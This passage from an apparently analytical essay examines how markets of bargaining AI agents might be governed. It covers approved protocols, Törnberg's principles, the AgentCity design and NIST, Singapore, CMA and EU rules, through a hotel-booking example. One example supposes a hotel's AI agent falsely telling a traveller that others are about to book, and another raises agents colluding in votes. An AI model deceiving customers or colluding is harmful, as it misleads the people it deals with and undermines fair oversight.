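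Under Hadfield and Koh's third idea, developers might be required to build agents that trade only through approved protocols or platforms, where an authority could monitor them or require them to disclose information. Unlike registration or licensing, this could change who makes the first offer or where the parties settle disputes. The approver could reject a protocol that reveals the buyer's price limit to the seller, but it could also reject a cheap new protocol because the established companies dislike it.

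Public and private bodies could share this work. In an earlier proposal by Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, governments would decide what results they want and license private regulators, and companies would have to hire one. Competing regulators might keep up with the technology better than a ministry would. But they would depend on fees from the companies they regulate, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw licences from lenient regulators.

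### Törnberg's seven principles

Törnberg's proposals, published in November 2026, are more about how an authority should behave than who it should be. He draws on Ostrom and on research into how organisations and scientific communities work. His example is scientific publishing by AI agents, so the last column of this table is an attempt to apply his principles to hotel booking.

| Principle | Törnberg's example from science | A possible counterpart in hotel booking |
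|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Researchers earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others' work | Agents that use shared ratings must also supply them |
| Accountable and contestable authority | Editors record their reasons, and an independent body hears appeals | A hotel removed from a directory gets the reason and can appeal |
| Separate functions | One process checks whether a paper is sound, another how important it is | One body checks that a hotel is genuine, another ranks it |
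| Independent judgement | Reviewers come from different operators and model families | Models from several companies decide a dispute |
| Criticism and correction | Published claims stay open to challenge | Hotels can have false ratings corrected |
| Human direction | People set the goals, and agents choose the methods | People limit what a protocol may do, and agents write the rest |
| Learning and adaptation | Researchers compare rules using matched groups of agents | A platform tests a new rule with the same agents before adopting it |

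Contestable authority is the most relevant principle here because it suits an authority that knows less than the people it governs. An appeals body would only have to decide whether the directory had followed its own published rules when it removed a particular guesthouse, not design a ranking system. But if those rules favoured large chains, the guesthouse could lose even if the appeal was conducted fairly.

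Törnberg describes several ways the principle could fail. An authority that promotes its best performers may concentrate power among those already established. Performance measures may encourage conformity or strategic behaviour. Appeals can repeat the original bias unless they are independent, which would be hard to arrange if the same AI model ranked the hotels and heard their complaints.

He offers the principles as hypotheses to test. To illustrate them, he runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents with machine-readable rules and a public record of decisions. He has not yet reported results from it, and even good results would be weak evidence about bargaining, since authors and reviewers do not negotiate a price.

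### Laws written by agents and judged by people

Ruan and Zhang's AgentCity is a more detailed design, in which agents make the laws, ordinary software carries them out, and humans deal with violations. Suppose the agents of hotels and travel agencies want a new rule on deposits. In the version planned for an experiment, they would proceed roughly like this:

1. At least five agents sponsor a proposal.
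2. The agents discuss it for up to three rounds.
3. They rank the competing proposals, with at least 60% of agents taking part. The voting method favours a proposal that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote.
4. Software checks the winner against fixed limits, such as a budget cap.
5. A special agent supplied by the system turns the proposal into program code.
6. The system publishes the code on a blockchain, where anyone can read it.

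Every agent has a human owner on record, who is penalised if the agent breaks the rules. Human adjudicators can freeze an agent's activity or order sanctions. The agents cannot change the founding contracts or the law-making procedure, so they control only the lowest of Ostrom's three levels of rules.

The people at the top level have interests of their own. In Ruan and Zhang's design, the founders who define the economy's purpose also provide its capital. The system supplies the agents that coordinate the debates and write the code, and Ruan and Zhang assume these agents are trustworthy. This is a large assumption, because Rehm's fishery experiment showed that the form of a ballot could decide whether a law passed.

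A feature intended to prevent manipulation could even hurt small traders. The system looks for agents that rank the proposals in suspiciously similar ways. With 20 proposals, identical rankings from five agents would be almost impossible if their preferences were unrelated. But guesthouses may all want low deposits and cheap arbitration, so they could submit very similar rankings without colluding. A human panel that treated this as collusion would break up the kind of coalition that small traders need.

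Ruan and Zhang also acknowledge that the design would not help if the human adjudicators failed and most of the agents were hostile. They accept that strategic voting remains possible, and claim only to make it more expensive.

The main experiment would place 200 agents in a shared economy for 200 rounds. It would compare no governance, instructions alone, enforceable contracts, and the full system with financial incentives and simulated human judges, with ten runs of each. When Ruan and Zhang described it in April 2026, they had completed only pilot studies with five agents, which showed the set-up was feasible. No later results seem to be public. The experiment would mainly measure cooperation and deception, which do not show who gains from the laws. Since the simulated agents would differ in ability, the researchers could also check whether more capable agents earn more after the group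 adopts their proposals.

Related designs are no further along. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) extends the same separation of powers to entire businesses run by agents and illustrates it with an imagined cross-border payment. Both papers come from the NetX Foundation, and the second relies on a NetX digital token, so the foundation would probably benefit if markets adopted that design.

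Ruan (2026) also argues, in *Governance by Design*, that existing public frameworks are not enough. He compares five of them, including the EU's AI Act, with a list of functions that the sociologist Talcott Parsons thought every society needs. He concludes that all five together would still leave gaps, because they mainly suit agents under one organisation's control. The exact gaps depend on whether one accepts Parsons' theory. Regardless of the theory, a company can supervise its own agents carefully and still use them to impose a lopsided protocol on others.

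A broader group of experts also regards these institutions as unfinished. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on non-binding research priorities for AI safety around a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Their list includes market mechanisms adapted to AI, bodies that would give guidance on acceptable AI behaviour, and systems for reputation, mediation and contracts between agents. The group found the most agreement on how to identify agents, and considered tools for detecting and remedying harm much less mature. It thinks rivals can work together on common protocols, but warns that companies may not adopt the same ones.

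### What governments have done

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on standards for agents. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes meetings, research into agents' identities and security, and voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards. The National Science Foundation invests in open-source protocols. None of this work governs how companies bargain. The security tests that NIST is developing could help consumers compare agents, and a similar public test of bargaining skill would help people who don't know that their agents are losing them money.

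When industry leads, people who understand the technology set the rules, but companies that can send engineers have an advantage. In spring 2026 NIST asked for comments on agent security and identity and invited people to listening sessions. Outsiders could therefore take part, though a guesthouse association would have needed technical help to do so.

In January 2026, Singapore published a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents. It advises them to limit what agents can do, decide when a human must approve an action, use technical controls throughout an agent's life, and help users act responsibly, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from MDDI, the country's digital ministry. A hotel could follow the framework by requiring a manager to approve large discounts. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible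 for their agents, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

British consumer law is binding and already covers AI agents. The CMA treats a business as responsible for its agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. If a hotel's agent falsely tells a traveller that three other people are about to book the room, the hotel could be breaking the law. The law therefore prohibits some negotiating tactics, although it does not specify who must make the first offer.

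Consumer law does less to protect a guesthouse that gets a poor deal from a booking platform, because the guesthouse is a business. It would have to rely mainly on its contract or on competition law. The CMA says businesses are responsible for prices that their AI systems help to set, and it worries that agents could weaken competition without an explicit agreement between companies.

Britain's CMA has a stronger power over companies with "strategic market status", meaning those it has formally found to hold a powerful position in a digital market. It can impose rules on their conduct. According to *AI and Consumer Markets*, by the international law firm Greenberg Traurig, the authorities are assessing whether this power could apply to agent ecosystems. On 30 October 2026, the four regulators in the DRCF published a joint statement on agents in the economy, setting out their current work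 and how they will cooperate, according to the web page for the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers*.

The European Union already restricts some market rules directly. Its Digital Markets Act binds companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, including Amazon for its marketplace and Booking for its hotel site. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above similar ones from other sellers or stop a hotel from charging less elsewhere. These rules would presumably still apply when a traveller's AI agent reads the rankings, although legislators did not write them with AI shoppers in mind. The EU's AI Act is less relevant because it deals mainly with the safety and transparency of AI systems, so a hotel could comply with it and still insist on a one-sided way of bargaining.

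### Sharing the work of making rules

The Digital Markets Act leaves most of a platform's rules to the platform and bans a few that legislators consider harmful. A similar approach could work for protocols that agents write themselves. The regulator could prohibit a few clearly bad rules, such as forcing a buyer to reveal her price limit or making a small claim cost more to pursue than it is worth, without having to find the best rule for every market. This would help people who have no vote on a protocol and still let traders use their knowledge of local conditions.

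In the earlier example, the weak side got 48 when the traders chose the right rule and the strong side took 60% of the surplus. If a public limit reduced the strong side's share to 52% without lowering the total, the weak side would get 57.6, more than the 55 it received under the regulator's single rule. *CoopEval* used a limit of this kind when it banned contracts that name a player. But companies may find ways around such a limit. For example, a protocol that cannot name a hotel chain could still favour any hotel with more than 10,000 bookings a year.

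Small traders could also have seats in the bodies that write protocols. Suppose A2A's committee kept its eight companies and added two members to represent small sellers and travellers. The companies could still win every vote by eight to two, though the new members would learn of proposals early. If changes needed nine votes, the two could block a bad rule, but any two companies could also block a good one. It might be better to require a majority of the companies and the consent of at least one new member. Somebody would have to pay for the new members' time, and Büthe and Mattli's findings suggest that these members would also need to agree on a position before the meetings.

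A committee seat does little for a trader that depends on a service the committee doesn't control. Patent law has a useful precedent. When companies agree on a technical standard, the owner of any patent needed to follow it usually promises to license that patent on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Suppose a patented design saves each manufacturer 1 dirham per device compared with the best alternative. Once everyone has adopted it, switching would cost another 20 dirhams per device, so without a promise the owner could demand up to 21. A FRAND promise should keep the fee closer to 1.

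Copying this promise exactly would achieve little in agent commerce, because A2A and ACP are already free to use. The expensive part is access to a directory, a payment service or a large group of shoppers. An authority could require a dominant company to admit any seller or agent that meets published security standards, and to charge comparable traders the same fee. This would make it less dangerous to depend on a dominant protocol. Companies would still dispute what "reasonable" means. Unwired Planet v Huawei, a British case about FRAND terms, began in 2014 and reached its final judgment in 2020. A guesthouse could not afford such a case, so it would need a published price or a cheap arbitrator.

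Audits would address losses that people fail to notice. An auditor could compare what similar travellers pay for the same room when they use different agents, or ask a platform to assign bookings at random to one of two rules. Suppose one rule shifts 1% of the surplus to hotels, and the hotels' share varies between bookings with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Detecting the shift would take about 9,800 bookings under each rule, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. A large platform might collect that many under one rule in a day, but a guesthouse with 50 bookings a year would need almost 200 years.

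Here the argument about knowledge favours an outside authority. The guesthouse understands its own rooms better than any regulator, but it cannot see the pattern across thousands of bookings. The platform can, but it has little reason to publish a pattern that benefits it. An auditor would therefore need a legal right to the platform's records. It would usually compare prices, because it could not calculate the surplus directly without knowing each side's limit. It would also need the backing of a regulator or court, since the platform could otherwise ignore a critical report.
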